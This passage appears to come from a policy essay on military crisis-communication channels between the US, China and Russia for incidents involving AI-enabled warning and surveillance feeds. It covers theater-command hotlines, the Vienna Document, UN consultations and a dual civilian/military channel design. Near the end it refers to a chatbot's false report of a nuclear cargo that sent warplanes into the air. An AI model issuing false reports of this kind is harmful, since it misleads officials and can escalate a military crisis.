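The current US–China talks could produce something similar. World Journal's *北京稱中美將簽軍事備忘錄* reports, again citing the South China Morning Post, that the two countries want contacts at the level of presidents, ministers and front-line commanders. The most important part would be a direct channel between the US Indo-Pacific Command and China's Eastern Theater Command, which faces Taiwan, Japan and the East China Sea. If an American drone strayed or a ship's reported position jumped near Taiwan, both headquarters would have the relevant radar tracks and could change what their own forces were doing.

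A line to a theater command would be less useful for a query about a missile base. China's nuclear missiles belong to its Rocket Force, which answers to the Central Military Commission in Beijing, so an officer at the Eastern Theater Command might not know what had left the garage and might have no right to ask. A channel run by the military would therefore also have to pass some queries between offices. It would have fewer handovers only if the line ended at the right headquarters, which for nuclear warning is probably one in Beijing.

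The officials now negotiating do not work in warning centres. The American delegation in November came from the Pentagon's policy office, and the Chinese one from the military's office for international cooperation. Experts cited by Kommersant consider the working group rather junior, and say that existing US–China arrangements suit collisions at sea or in the air but not a nuclear crisis or a confrontation over Taiwan. This criticism matters less for faulty feeds than for most other subjects, because many feed errors begin as small incidents about one ship or one drone, where the ability to check a track is more useful than seniority. Low rank becomes a problem if the incident grows and nobody on the line has the authority to make commitments.

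Melanie Sisson, who devised the four-phase model of an AI-powered crisis, told VOA that communication should quickly reach both countries' leaders if an incident affected nuclear command systems. A duty officer would need a rule for recognising such an incident, because A's staff might know only that some screens show conflicting data. The missile-warning conferences of 1979 offer a model because each level had its own participants and most alarms never went past the first level.

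Denny Roy of the East-West Center in Hawaii expects the memorandum, if signed, to leave the strategic dispute untouched, but he thinks conversations between commanders could stop one side from mistaking some of the other's moves for hostile acts. The South China Morning Post would judge the agreement by whether it names officials with the authority to talk and keeps the line open during political disputes. Experience with the DTL gives little reason to expect that the line would stay open.

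One hopeful sign is that China announced the memorandum first and, according to Kommersant, wants it more than Washington does. Chinese leaders have long suspected that such agreements make American operations near China safer, so either they have changed their minds or they expect this text to restrain those operations. American agencies may be arguing about that, although Kommersant gives no details of what each agency wants.

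### Vienna, New York and Moscow

The Vienna Document already contains something like a query. A member worried by another's unusual military activity can ask for an explanation, and the other must reply within 48 hours. Members also commit to reporting and clarifying hazardous military incidents, and each names a contact point for this. A stray missile or a drone with a spoofed receiver would fit that clause well.

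In February 2022 Ukraine used the procedure for unusual activity to ask Russia about the troops near its border. Russia did not answer and invaded less than two weeks after the request. Its silence gave Ukraine some information, since a government with no plan to attack would have had a strong reason to reply. But the procedure cannot make a government that is about to attack explain itself honestly, and its 48-hour deadline for replies is far too long for a false alarm.

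Miotto's approach also can't work for the United States and China, because China does not belong to the OSCE and the document's measures apply to forces in Europe and Central Asia. Within Europe, Russia could block any new chapter on AI because OSCE members decide by consensus.

A European arrangement would be more useful for interference that affects many countries at once. During the North Sea interference of November 2026, no single government had all the readings. If each state had told a common office when and where it detected interference, the office could have mapped the affected area within hours and narrowed down the source. Such reports would reveal little that is secret, because airlines and shipping companies already hold much of the data. A state that had caused the interference would presumably send nothing, but its neighbours' readings could still show where the signal came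 from.

The United Nations has begun to discuss military AI but has not built a channel for it. In December 2024, over Russia's opposition, the General Assembly passed a resolution on AI in the military domain that asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. These consultations and work like the UNIDIR exercise could produce common definitions and a standard form, which two rivals might accept more easily from the UN than from each other.

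The UN is unlikely to go much further soon. China's foreign ministry wants the UN to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak, but it was speaking about AI in general. Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, VOA reports. A UN office would also depend entirely on what members chose to submit. It could review a sealed log a year after an incident if both sides agreed, but it could not tell a watch officer what was on the road during the incident.

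Washington and Moscow, by contrast, already have risk reduction centres that could host the channel. But since New START expired, they have had no treaty to keep them talking about new problems such as AI-enabled feeds.

A three-way dialogue might eventually fill part of that gap. Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised to talk about reducing nuclear risks. Their declaration, published by Global Times as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI, warning systems or surveillance. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* points out that it also sets no date or format for the talks. Putin said that nobody would have to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

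China has always refused three-way talks on cutting nuclear arsenals because its own is much smaller, but talks about false alarms would not require it to give up any warheads. City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration* reports that Xi called at the same summit for open channels and for mechanisms to prevent and manage crises. If the dialogue ever meets, errors in missile warning would be a sensible first subject, and American and Russian officers have decades of experience with them to share with their Chinese counterparts.

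### When a message reaches the wrong office

The most likely outcome between the United States and China is two channels, a civilian one for AI models and a military one for incidents. The IAPS paper recommends this arrangement, and the two governments have started to build it. Some incidents will belong to both channels. An AI model was at fault in the chatbot's false report of a nuclear cargo, so the report would belong in the civilian channel. But once warplanes were in the air, Chinese naval officers most needed to hear about it, so it would belong in the military channel too.

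A government that did not want to answer could use this overlap to claim that the message had gone to the wrong office. The agreements should therefore state that a message received by either desk counts as received by the government, and that the desk must pass it on at once. Having two desks would then be an advantage, as it was on 11 September 2001, when the State Department's centre could reach Moscow while the Pentagon's link was down.

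Two desks can also contradict each other. Indian accounts conflicted over how Pakistan's request to talk arrived in May 2025, but this did little harm because both described the same request. During a false alarm, B's army might write that three snowploughs had left the base while B's foreign ministry, working from an older report, denied that anything had moved. If both desks used the same reference number for each incident, A's staff could at least see that the two messages concerned the same vehicles and ask which was later.
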